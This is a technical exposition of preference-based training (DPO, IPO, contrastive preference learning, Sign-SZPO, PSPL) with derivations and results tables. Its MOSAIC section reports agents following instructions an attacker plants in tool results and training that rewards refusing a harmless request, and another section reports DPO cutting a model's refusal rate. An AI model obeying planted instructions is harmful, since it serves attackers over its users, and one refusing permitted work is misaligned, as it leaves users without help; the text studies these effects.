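The policy should maximise its expected return minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. Let $V(s)$ be the most it can expect from state $s$ onwards after subtracting the penalties, and let $Q(s,a)$ be the same quantity once it has committed to action $a$. The best policy is then

$$\pi^\star(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\beta}\right)$$

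Taking logarithms shows that $\beta \ln (\pi^\star/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals $Q(s,a) - V(s)$ at every step.

The rewards enter through each step's luck, which Knox and colleagues remove when they define regret for random environments. With the penalties counted, it is

$$\ell_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - Q(s_t, a_t)$$

Replacing each $Q$ by $r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - \ell_t$ and adding up the steps cancels all the intermediate values. The value after the end of the task is zero, which leaves

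$$\beta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \ln \frac{\pi^\star(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(\tau) - V(s_0) - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \ell_t$$

The left side is a score that anyone can compute from the two policies. It equals the return, minus the value of the start, minus the attempt's total luck. If both attempts in a pair have the same start, $V(s_0)$ cancels when the judge compares them. If the environment is deterministic, every $\ell_t$ is zero. The gap between the two scores is then exactly the gap in return, and it can replace that gap in the Bradley–Terry formula. This gives the DPO loss:

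$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(\tau_w^i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau_w^i)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(\tau_l^i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau_l^i)}\right)$$

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derived this for language models that write one token at a time. Generating text this way meets both conditions, because the two replies share a prompt and adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text. They also proved that restricting scores to this form loses no generality in that setting, because for any reward on single tokens, some policy implies the same verdicts and the same best behaviour.

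The extension is harder outside that setting. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) instead applies the penalty to how often the policy visits each state and takes each action. The resulting loss contains the reference policy's visit frequencies, which are hard to compute, and the derivation still needs deterministic transitions and a shared start.

### One gradient step

Call the quantity inside $\sigma$ the margin $m$. A gradient step moves the policy's parameters in the direction

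$$\beta\, \sigma(-m)\, \big[\nabla \ln \pi(\tau_w) - \nabla \ln \pi(\tau_l)\big]$$

As in the loss for a reward model, the factor $\sigma(-m)$ gives little weight to pairs that already fit.

Suppose the delivery robot's reference policy makes attempts A, B and C equally often. The policy has one adjustable number per attempt, and an attempt's probability is proportional to the exponential of its number. The judge prefers A to B. With $\beta = 1$ and a step size of 1, the update adds 0.5 to A's number, subtracts 0.5 from B's and leaves C's unchanged.

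| | A | B | C | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 | 0.69 |
| After the step | 50.6% | 18.6% | 30.7% | 1 | 0.31 |

C becomes slightly less likely, although no verdict involved it, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. A second step on the same pair would be about half as large, since $\sigma(-1)$ is 0.27.

A real policy assigns probabilities to actions instead of storing a separate number for each attempt. Since $\ln \pi(\tau)$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of the attempt's actions, the step pushes up the log-probability of every action in A and pushes down that of every action in B, all with the same weight. Where the two attempts take the same action in the same state, the pushes cancel. If A and B follow the same corridor and diverge only at the last door, the pair trains only the decisions from that door onwards.

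### When luck decides the outcome

Now give the agent a single choice. A safe action pays 0. A risky action pays 20 with probability 0.2 and −1 otherwise, which averages 3.2. A Bradley–Terry judge who compares outcomes prefers the risky attempt with probability

$$0.2\,\sigma(20) + 0.8\,\sigma(-1) \approx 0.2 + 0.215 = 41.5\%$$

The policy assigns a probability to the action, not to its result, so a risky attempt has the same DPO score whether it won or lost. DPO therefore fits the verdicts best when the implied probability of preferring the risky action is 41.5%. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that picks each action half the time, the trained policy chooses the risky action 41.5% of the time, for an expected payoff of 1.33. The optimal policy under the penalised objective chooses it $\sigma(3.2) \approx 96\%$ of the time, for an expected payoff of 3.07.

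The luck term is 16.8 after a win and −4.2 after a loss. It averages to zero before the logistic function is applied, but not after. A win of 20 can give the risky action at most one favorable verdict, the same as a win of 5.

More data doesn't help, because 41.5% is the true rate. A weaker penalty makes things worse. At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO chooses the risky action only 3% of the time, while the optimal policy almost always chooses it.

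A separate reward model can avoid this problem if it takes the result as input as well as the action. It would score the win, the loss and the safe payoff separately, and reinforcement learning would average those scores over the outcomes that occur. However, the fitted gap between the win and the safe payoff must be more than four times the gap between the safe payoff and the loss. Verdicts on a true gap of 20 are unanimous, and with the penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}d^2$ used earlier, 100 unanimous verdicts gave a fitted gap of 3.36, which is too small. A thousand would give about 5.2, which is enough.

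How much this matters for a language-model agent depends on its tools. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) describes the agent's next state as a combination of its current state, its action and the environment's feedback. If the same call always returns the same feedback, as with a calculator, the transition is deterministic and the derivation holds. A live web search, a simulated customer or a server that sometimes times out makes the transition partly random. Developers can remove some of this randomness by storing each tool result and replaying it whenever an attempt makes the same call, but the agent then learns what works for those stored results rather than what works on average.

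### Learning from a judge of decisions

A judge who scores decisions by regret avoids the problem. The risky action has a regret of 0 and the safe one a regret of 3.2, so this judge prefers the risky attempt 96% of the time, whether or not it succeeded. DPO fits that rate and reaches the penalised optimum.

This follows from the first line of the derivation, where $\beta \ln(\pi^\star/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals $Q - V$ at each step. That difference is minus the regret of the action when the penalty is subtracted from the reward. It has no luck term because the formula does not yet include the outcome. It also has no start value, so the two clips can begin in different states and stop before the task ends.

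Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, built a training method on this fact. They replace the KL penalty with a bonus for acting randomly, of strength $\alpha$, which amounts to using a uniform reference policy. The loss on a pair of clips is

$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\alpha \sum_{t} \gamma^t \ln \pi(a_t^w \mid s_t^w) - \alpha \sum_{t} \gamma^t \ln \pi(a_t^l \mid s_t^l)\right)$$

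where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. They prove that with unlimited verdicts from a judge who follows the regret model, the method recovers the best policy in any Markov decision process, random or not. DPO is the special case of one-step clips with a shared start. Working with probabilities also removes the constant that verdicts leave undetermined in a reward model: adding the same amount to every action's log-probability would make the probabilities add up to something other than 1.

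With a limited dataset, many policies fit the verdicts equally well, and some of them give high probability to actions that aren't in the data. Suppose $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are 1. A policy that gives the chosen and rejected clips log-probabilities of −5 and −6 has the same loss as one that gives them −15 and −16, although the second makes both clips far less likely and other behaviour more likely. Hejna and colleagues multiply the rejected clip's sum by a number $\lambda$ below 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the margins become −2 and −7, so the loss is lower for the policy that stays closer to the data.

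Contrastive preference learning was tested on six tasks with a simulated robot arm. The clips were 64 steps long and came from policies that succeeded about half the time, and a program judged them by estimating regret. The main baseline fitted a reward model and then ran an offline reinforcement learning algorithm on it. With one verdict for every two clips, contrastive preference learning did better than earlier methods on five of the six tasks when the policy received the robot's state directly, and about equally well on most tasks when it received camera images. Training from images took 10.2 hours and used 2.1 million parameters, compared with 16.5 hours and 9.6 million parameters for the main baseline. Its advantage grew with more verdicts per clip.

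Those verdicts were generated to follow the regret model, which favours the method. The results with human verdicts were more mixed. Hejna and colleagues used 100 or 500 human verdicts per dataset on simulated walking and hopping robots. They first fitted a separate model to predict the person's verdicts on further pairs.

| Dataset | Contrastive preference learning | Reward model and offline RL | Transformer reward model and offline RL |
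|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium and expert attempts | 109.2 | 99.9 | 110.2 |
| Walker, replayed training attempts | 48.3 | 71.6 | 76.6 |
| Hopper, medium and expert attempts | 109.1 | 88.6 | 86.7 |
| Hopper, replayed training attempts | 72.4 | 60.2 | 78.9 |

Hejna and colleagues suspect that the walker result was poor because of the judge, a single person who followed rules planned in advance and may not have followed the regret model. This is plausible, but they do not test it. The method also requires knowing the judge's discount factor, which is hard to find out, and it uses a lot of memory for long clips. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on the method to train safer policies offline.

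### Unanimous verdicts and the penalty

DPO also has a problem with unanimous verdicts, which include the verdict on any pair judged only once. If the judge always picks A over B, the best-fitting margin is infinite, just as the gap between fitted scores was. The margin is $\beta$ times a difference of log-ratios, so that difference must also be infinite, whatever the value of $\beta$, and the fitted policy never produces B. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note that the penalty weakens as the preferences become more deterministic.

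"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" traces the problem to what DPO and standard RLHF implicitly maximise. Under the Bradley–Terry model, both maximise the average log-odds of winning against an attempt from the data, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a win rate from 50% to 60% adds 0.41, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3. A small improvement on a nearly certain win can therefore outweigh any penalty.

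Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the win rate itself:

$$\max_\pi \; P(\pi \succ \mu) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\mu$ is the policy that produced the data. A win rate can't exceed 1, so the penalty still limits how far the policy moves from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy makes each attempt $\tau$ with probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\, e^{P(\tau \succ \mu)/\beta}$ (*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, 2024). *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes IPO as the usual RLHF objective with a different reward.

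IPO also needs no reward model. Let $h$ be the difference of log-ratios between the chosen and rejected attempts, without the factor $\beta$. Each pair can enter the calculation in two orders. In one order the first attempt won, and the target for $h$ is $1/\beta$. In the other it lost, and the target is 0. Averaging the two squared errors gives, apart from a constant,

$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

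Training thus moves the gap between the two attempts in every pair towards a fixed, finite value, and narrows any gap that exceeds it. The table shows how often the fitted policy makes A when A and B are the only possible attempts and the reference policy makes each half the time.

| Verdicts for A | DPO, $\beta = 1$ | DPO, $\beta = 10$ | IPO, $\beta = 1$ | IPO, $\beta = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
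| 73 of 100 | 73.0% | 52.5% | 55.7% | 50.6% |
| 100 of 100 | 100% | 100% | 62.2% | 51.2% |

Making the penalty ten times larger does not change DPO's result in the second row. In practice, developers stop training long before the margin becomes very large, and according to Alfano and colleagues they usually run DPO for only a few passes over the data. The number of passes then limits how far the policy moves from the reference model, which $\beta$ was supposed to do.

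The evidence for IPO is mostly from small problems. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues compared it with DPO on simple choices among a few actions, and *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) summarises the result as DPO overfitting where IPO could avoid it. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) gives the same bounded-reward argument for using an IPO-style objective in safety training. Results were less favourable in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), which trained language models on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, then tested them on common sense and mathematics, which those conversations hardly touch. Scores fell markedly after both DPO and IPO, so bounding the gap on the recorded pairs evidently does not protect behaviour missing from those pairs. Adding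 a penalty computed on the reference policy's own kind of data prevented the fall.

Like Nash learning, IPO maximises wins rather than returns and doesn't solve the problem of luck. In the risky example, IPO with $\beta = 1$ chooses the risky action 48% of the time, and no value of $\beta$ raises that above 50%.

### When the chosen attempt becomes less likely

DPO often makes chosen attempts less likely. Its loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, and that gap can grow while both attempts lose probability. For example, if the chosen attempt falls from 10% to 5% and the rejected one from 10% to 0.5%, the loss with $\beta = 1$ drops from 0.69 to 0.10. The 14.5 percentage points they lose go to other attempts, which the judge may never have seen.

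The chosen attempt can become less likely because real policies share parameters between attempts. This can't happen in the one-step example above, where each attempt has its own number. Suppose the robot's policy has a single adjustable number $w$ and makes each attempt with probability proportional to $e^{w \times \text{speed}}$. The robot drives at speed 2 in attempt A, speed 1 in attempt B, and speed 5 in attempt X, where it crashes. The dataset contains only the verdict that A beats B. Training raises $w$ from 0 to 1, which lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.31. But the probability of A falls from 33% to 4.7%, while the probability of X rises to 94%.

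*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proves that DPO can fail this way in a constructed case where the policy class is limited and the data lacks two of the possible actions. There, DPO extrapolates wrongly to the missing actions, and the recorded attempts lose probability.

Rafailov and colleagues argue that some decline is to be expected. Averaged over the reference policy's own attempts, the log-ratio is

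$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\beta \ln \frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}\right] = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

This is negative whenever the two policies differ. Developers commonly prepare the reference policy by training it to imitate the chosen attempts. Those attempts are then typical of the reference policy, so their average log-probability has to fall. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a model to summarise forum posts, the log-ratios of both chosen and rejected summaries fell if the model had first been trained to imitate the chosen ones. Without that step, the log-ratios of the chosen summaries stayed above zero.

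Whether a falling average log-ratio is a bad sign depends on where the probability goes. If the reference policy makes two attempts equally often, and training shifts the shares to 90% for the better attempt and 10% for the worse, the average log-ratio is −0.51, even though the better attempt's probability has nearly doubled.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Unintentional Unalignment* that DPO can make the preferred answer less likely. They trained three language models on a single prompt with one-word answers, which rules out long replies and conflicting examples as causes. In every setting, the probability of the preferred word fell by at least 0.21 at some point during training, averaged over ten runs. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01 and the probability of "Yes" rose. The model represents "No" and "Never"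 similarly, so training it to favour one over the other mostly changes features they don't share, and those features can favour a word with the opposite meaning. Training with IPO gave similar results.

The same effect made a model less safe in a realistic case. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs meant to make it refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because training moved probability from the preferred refusals to replies that complied.

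Their measure of risk compares the model's internal representations of the two replies. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the model's hidden vectors over the chosen reply's tokens, and $H_l$ the same for the rejected reply. The centred hidden embedding similarity is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

A higher score means the replies are more similar and the risk of displacement is greater. In tests on preference datasets, the score identified the pairs that contributed most to displacement, while other similarity measures did not.

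Removing the high-scoring pairs prevented the loss of refusals better than the more common remedy, which is to add a term that rewards the chosen reply's log-probability. Alfano and colleagues describe ORPO, a method with such a term that merges imitation and preference training into one stage and drops the reference policy. They expect the term to stop probability from moving outside the dataset. The term does work against this, but *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* shows that DPO with an added imitation term still fails on the paper's constructed case. That paper replaces the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which rises much faster when the policy gives high probability to attempts that are rare under the reference policy.

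These results are a concern for pairs made by damaging a good attempt, because the two attempts are nearly identical. A developer who uses such pairs should plot the log-probability of the chosen attempts as well as the margin, and read what the policy produces when that log-probability falls. The fall doesn't always happen. In a toy task small enough to track every possible attempt, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO seemed to keep a good deal of probability on the chosen attempt, though the curves were very noisy.

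### Whole attempts and single steps in language-model agents

Developers now apply the loss to complete runs of agents that search, call tools and then answer. *OffSeeker* (2026) trained a research agent this way to avoid the cost of online reinforcement learning. An earlier version of the agent, trained by imitation, made several attempts at each task, and a language model scored them for logic, factual accuracy and overall quality. The developers paired each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst, which gave four pairs per task. They then dropped pairs with equal scores, leaving about 21,000.

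DPO uses one verdict to train every decision in a long attempt. If the agent searched well but misread one page and answered wrongly, DPO lowers the probability of the good searches as well as the misreading. Only other pairs can correct this. When an action appears equally often in chosen and rejected attempts, the increases and decreases in its probability roughly cancel over many pairs, while an action that regularly causes failure keeps losing probability.

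Rafailov and colleagues found a sign that this works for text. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary and job level. A model trained with DPO on whole summaries gave low implied scores to the altered words and ordinary scores to most of the rest. They present this as a qualitative example, and a summary is far shorter than an agent's run.

The length of the attempts can also be an obstacle. In *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026), an agent decides which insurance policy documents to retrieve before a decision on whether to cover a treatment. The recorded attempts lasted 3 to 8 steps, but the agent had to work for up to 20. DPO on whole attempts could not extrapolate to the longer runs, so the developers instead compared each step of the better attempt with the step at the same position in the worse one.

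*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (Truong, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for an agent that plans, calls tools and checks its evidence. The current policy makes four attempts at each question. Each attempt scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with small deductions for tool calls and length. The best and worst attempts form a pair. Besides applying the usual loss to the whole pair, Truong, Pandey and colleagues match steps with similar actions, tools and memory across the two attempts, and apply a DPO loss to each match. A final version gives less weight to matches that the policy already gets right.

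| Training | Bamboogle (search) | 2Wiki (search) | GAIA (general agent tasks) | AIME24 (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.4% | 60.0% | 17.2% | 16.7% |
| DPO on whole attempts | 61.6% | 61.5% | 21.3% | 30.0% |
| With matched steps | 76.0% | 76.0% | 36.2% | 43.3% |
| With matched steps and reweighting | 81.6% | 81.5% | 41.7% | 50.0% |

DPO on whole attempts helped only a little on the search tasks, while matching steps helped a lot. The last two rows differ by only two problems on AIME24, which has 30, but the larger gains appear on all four tests.

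Truong and colleagues attribute the gain to better credit assignment, but matching steps adds no new verdicts from the judge. Every matched step in the winning attempt still counts as the better one, even if it was a mistake. The gain could also come from how the loss saturates. On a whole attempt, many small changes in log-probability add up to a large margin $m$, and the factor $\sigma(-m)$ then shrinks the gradient on every step at once. With matched steps, each pair of steps has its own margin and keeps training the policy until that margin is large. The ablation does not separate the two explanations.

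Matching steps also departs from the derivation. The two steps usually start from different states, so the values of those states don't cancel the way they do for whole attempts with a shared start. The comparison would be sound if a judge had compared the two decisions by regret, but in both papers the labels come from how the whole attempts turned out.

The same paper relates DPO to the reinforcement learning that developers use with a reward model. When rewards are only 0 or 1 and the policy compares each attempt with the average of its group, the update is a weighted average, over all pairs of a success and a failure, of

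$$\nabla \ln \pi(\tau^+) - \nabla \ln \pi(\tau^-)$$

This is also the direction of a DPO step when the attempts are freshly sampled from the current policy and the usual limits on update size don't apply. Under those conditions, DPO and reinforcement learning with one reward per attempt differ in how much weight they give each pair, so both have the same difficulty telling good steps from bad.

Sun and colleagues assign credit more cleanly by branching the attempts from a common state in the middle of a run. The shared steps and the start value then cancel exactly in the loss. This requires more attempts per task and an environment that the developer can return to the same state.

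## Asking the judge while training continues

Training changes the agent's behaviour, so verdicts on its old attempts become less useful, as the Pong test by Christiano and colleagues showed. In online training, the pairs come from the current policy, so the judge sees the agent's latest mistakes.

Each online run needs new verdicts from the judge and has to wait for them, whereas a developer can reuse a fixed dataset for any number of training runs. It is therefore important how much the agent learns from each verdict.

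### Turning verdicts into rewards

A simple approach is to use the judge's verdicts directly as rewards, without a reward model. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues do this in MOSAIC, a method for training language-model agents to use tools safely (*Learning When to Act or Refuse*, 2026). Before each action, the agent can write out a safety check, and it can end a task by calling a refusal tool.

For each task, the current policy makes four attempts. A language model, GPT-4o, compares every pair in random order, using six calls in total, and may declare a tie. An attempt earns 1 for each win, 0.5 for each tie and 0 for each loss, so its total reward is between 0 and 3.

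In one group from the training run, the user asked for a summary of recent research on sound frequencies used in therapy. In one attempt the agent refused, in another it gave a general answer, in a third it listed common frequency ranges, and in a fourth it found a research paper among the available files and summarised it.

| Attempt | Against the refusal | Against the general answer | Against the list | Against the file summary | Reward | Reward minus average |
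|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | – | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| General answer | 0 | – | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| List of frequencies | 0 | 0.5 | – | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| File summary | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | – | 2.5 | 1 |

The last column determines the direction of training. Training makes both the file summary and the refusal more likely, even though the request was harmless and the judge was instructed to prefer a helpful answer when in doubt. The verdicts are also inconsistent, although adding up the wins still gives a ranking. The file summary beat the refusal and the refusal beat the general answer, but the general answer tied with the file summary.

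The six comparisons always give out six points in total, so the average reward is 1.5 whether all four attempts are excellent or all four are dangerous. You therefore can't tell from the rewards whether the agent is becoming safer, and need a separate test to find out. A narrow win also earns as much as a wide one, as in Nash learning.

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), normally divides the last column by the group's standard deviation, which is 0.79 here. This magnifies small differences. If five of the six comparisons are ties, the rewards are 2, 1.5, 1.5 and 1, and the standard deviation is only 0.35. The winner of the one decided comparison then gets an advantage of 1.41, more than the 1.26 that the file summary gets for two wins and a tie, so a single mistaken verdict can have a large effect. MOSAIC also adds a reward for correct formatting and subtracts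 a penalty for long turns. When all four attempts tie, only these terms are left to train on.

Over 80 training steps with 24 comparisons each, the share of ties rose from about 50% to 75%, so the number of decided comparisons per step fell from about 12 to 6. The judge also picked the attempt it saw first about 60% of the time. Random ordering keeps this bias from favouring any attempt on average, but the bias still adds noise.

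Agarwal and colleagues trained four models and tested them on tasks from other sources. The table compares each model before and after training. Planted instructions are commands that an attacker hides in a tool's results.

| Model | Refuses malicious tasks | Refuses harmless tasks | Follows planted instructions | Completes harmless tasks in the attack benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% | 40% → 33% | 90% → 84% |
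| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% | 46% → 43% | 44% → 85% |
| Phi-4 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% | 28% → 39% | 78% → 91% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 98% → 98% | 34% → 39% | 30% → 18% | 84% → 79% |

Phi-4 refused too much before training, and training made it more useful but less safe. Most of these results come from one run per model, and results vary considerably between runs. In six further runs, Qwen2.5-7B refused 75% to 94% of malicious tasks, and the worst run hardly improved on the untrained model.

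The main argument for comparing attempts is that a judge who only labels each one "appropriate" or "inappropriate" often gives the whole group the same label, which leaves the agent nothing to learn from. When trained with such labels, Qwen2.5-7B followed planted instructions 44% of the time, against 25% to 43% in the six repeated runs with comparisons. It refused 79% of malicious tasks, which was within the range of those runs. This is modest evidence for comparisons. The test used only two labels, and scoring each attempt from 1 to 10 might have closed the gap.

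Comparing every pair takes many more judgments as groups grow. *ArenaRL* (2026) has its judge compare agents' attempts in both orders, and tests five tournament layouts that balance accuracy against the number of comparisons. A plain knockout among 16 attempts takes 15 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair, but one mistake by the judge can eliminate a good attempt in the first round. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), which trains models to write long texts, uses the win rate across all pairs as a baseline.

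### Using only the direction of the verdict

*Sign-SZPO*, by Qining Zhang and Lei Ying, extracts less from the verdicts and in return assumes less about the judge. Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters and $V(\theta)$ its expected return. Each update goes as follows:

1. Draw a random number for every parameter from a standard normal distribution. Call the list of numbers $v$, and make a second policy with parameters $\theta + \mu v$, where $\mu$ sets the size of the change.
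2. Run both policies to get $N$ pairs of batches, with $D$ attempts in each batch.
3. Have the judge pick the batch with the better average in each pair.
4. Take a majority vote. If the changed policy wins, add $\alpha v$ to the parameters, where $\alpha$ is the step size. If it loses, subtract $\alpha v$.

The method works because, for a small change,

$$V(\theta + \mu v) - V(\theta) \approx \mu \, \langle \nabla V(\theta), v \rangle$$

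The gradient $\nabla V$ is the direction in which the return rises fastest. If the changed policy is better, $v$ has a positive dot product with the gradient, and if it is worse, $-v$ does. Suppose there are two parameters, the gradient is $(3, 4)$ and $v$ is $(1, -0.5)$. The dot product is $3 - 2 = 1$, so the changed policy is better and the update follows $v$. This moves the second parameter the wrong way, but the return still rises, and such errors cancel out over many random draws.

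The vote works without a known link function because the method needs only the direction. A win rate of 73% implies a gap of 1 under the logistic link and about 1.4 under the linear link used earlier, with $c = 1/6$, but the changed policy is better under both. Any link works as long as it is smooth, rises with the gap and treats the two sides alike. By contrast, reward models and DPO need a particular link to turn verdicts into scores. The method also doesn't need the deterministic environment that DPO's derivation relies on.

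Luck can still mislead the vote. In an example from the paper, the old policy always earns 1. The new policy takes a sure 2 with probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise gambles on a 20% chance of 5 and an 80% chance of nothing. The gamble is worth 1 on average, so the new policy's expected return is $1 + \varepsilon$ and it is always the better one. But an error-free judge who compares single attempts prefers it with probability

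$$\varepsilon + 0.2\,(1 - \varepsilon) = 0.2 + 0.8\,\varepsilon$$

This is below one half unless $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.375. A Bradley–Terry judge's mistakes lower the threshold to 0.277 but don't remove it.

At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the new policy earns 1.3 on average but wins only 44% of single comparisons. Taking more votes (raising $N$) reduces the effect of the judge's errors but not of luck, so here it would make the wrong answer more certain. Larger batches (raising $D$) average out the luck before the judge decides. If ties go to a coin toss, the new policy wins about 60% of comparisons between batches of five and about 96% between batches of a hundred. But people can't reliably average a hundred attempts in their heads.

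Zhang and Ying prove that, with well-chosen step sizes, the expected length of the gradient at a randomly chosen update is at most of the order

$$\sqrt{d}\left(\sqrt{\frac{H}{T}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sigma'(0)}\,N^{1/4}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon_D}\right)$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Here $d$ is the number of parameters, $H$ the length of an attempt, $T$ the number of updates, and $\sigma'(0)$ the slope of the link function at zero, which is 1/4 for Bradley–Terry. The last quantity, $\varepsilon_D$, is the gap in expected return below which comparisons of batches of $D$ attempts may point the wrong way. It is at most of the order $H/\sqrt{D}$.

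A small gradient means that no small change to the policy would help much, but the policy may still be mediocre. Halving the first term takes four times as many updates, but more updates alone can't remove the other two terms. Halving the second takes 16 times as many votes, and halving the limit on the third takes batches 16 times as large.

The factor $\sqrt{d}$ is a concern for large networks. Even with a perfect judge, the average cosine between an update and the gradient is about $0.8/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.01 for the paper's robot controllers with 6,000 parameters and would be 0.000025 for a network with a billion. Zhang and Ying expect the factor to matter less when a developer adjusts only a small part of a language model, but they did not test this.

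Their main experiments used two simulated robots and 1,000 updates, with one pair of attempts per update. The simulated judges followed either a logistic or a linear link, while the competing methods that need a link always used the logistic one. The table shows the final policy's average return over 50 runs. ZPG is the researchers' earlier method, which also perturbs the policy but uses the link function to estimate the gap's size.

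| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |
| DPO on fresh pairs | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |

ZPG did slightly better than Sign-SZPO when its assumption about the link was right, but worse when it was wrong. With the wrong link, ZPG lost about 390 on one robot and 250 on the other, while Sign-SZPO lost about 50 on each.

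The large lead over the reward model is less informative. The researchers fitted that model before training the policy and never updated it with new verdicts, the same arrangement that failed in Pong. An unusually large panel of 101 simulated judges also compared every pair. If each judge is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. The robots' movements were mostly predictable too, so luck played little part. In a separate test on a grid with random movements, where every update used 1,000 attempts and 100 judges, Sign-SZPO matched the best competitors under the logistic link and learned faster than them under the linear one.

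### Choosing the next pair

Another way to save the judge's time is to ask about the pair whose verdict would be most informative. In *Dueling RL*, Saha, Pacchiano and Lee assume a Bradley–Terry judge whose score is a weighted sum of known features of the whole attempt. In each round, the method fits the weights to the verdicts so far and discards every policy that is clearly worse than another, given the uncertainty in the weights. It then runs the two remaining policies whose difference in score is most uncertain.

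Suppose the delivery robot's attempts have two features, parcels delivered and doors scratched, and the judge has compared 100 pairs that differ by one delivery and four that differ by one scratch. Ignoring constants, the uncertainty about a feature's weight is one over the square root of the number of comparisons, so it is 0.1 for deliveries and 0.5 for scratches. The next pair should therefore differ in scratches, as long as both policies being compared could still be the best.

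When the transition probabilities are known, the total shortfall from the best policy grows roughly as $d\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, where $d$ is now the number of features. The average shortfall per round halves when the number of rounds quadruples. The bound also has the same factor for lopsided pairs as the offline guarantee of Zhan and colleagues. If the transition probabilities are unknown, the bound gains terms that grow with the number of states and actions.

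The paper has no experiments. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues call the paper's algorithm computationally infeasible in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2026), because the computation grows exponentially with the state space. Their method, PSPL, replaces the search over pairs of policies with random sampling. It also starts from an offline dataset, which may have been rated by a poor judge.

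The rationality constant $\beta$ measures how consistently the rater follows their own scores, and $\lambda$ measures how close those scores are to the true reward. A rater with a high $\beta$ and a low $\lambda$ consistently prefers the wrong attempts.

PSPL first uses the dataset to form a posterior, a probability distribution over the possible rewards and transition probabilities. It then repeats four steps:

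1. Draw two guesses about the reward and the environment from the posterior.
2. Calculate the best policy for each guess.
3. Run each policy once and have the rater compare the attempts.
4. Update the posterior.

While much is still uncertain, the two guesses tend to lead to different policies, and the judge's verdict helps to decide between them. As the posterior narrows, the policies become more alike. The attempts made during training don't have to be good, because only the final policy counts.

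An exact posterior is hard to calculate, so the practical version approximates draws from it. It makes each guess by adding noise to the starting assumptions and refitting the model to a random selection of the verdicts, keeping each offline verdict with probability 0.6 and each online verdict with probability 0.75.

Agnihotri and colleagues prove that the final policy's shortfall shrinks as $1/\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ online comparisons, and exponentially with the size of the offline dataset if the rater is good enough. The exponential rate needs caution because the bound has no separate term for whether the offline attempts cover the best policy's behaviour, and earlier examples showed that a large dataset can leave that behaviour out. The printed formula also implies that a less knowledgeable rater makes fewer mistakes, which is backwards and appears to come from a sign error in the proof.

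The experiments give better support for the role of the rater. On two small control problems, better raters and larger datasets both reduced the shortfall. PSPL beat the method from *Dueling RL* and an earlier sampling method. The second comparison is fairer because the earlier sampling method also had the offline data, while the method from *Dueling RL* started without any data. PSPL also beat DPO and IPO trained offline, but those methods could not collect new verdicts, so the result doesn't show that PSPL's way of choosing pairs helped.

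Developers don't usually know how good a rater is. The researchers suggest estimating $\beta$ from the data, but say that $\lambda$ can't really be estimated from a single environment. PSPL did worse with wrong values but still did better than the other methods. In text-to-image generation, PSPL scored higher than the earlier sampling method on automatic quality measures.

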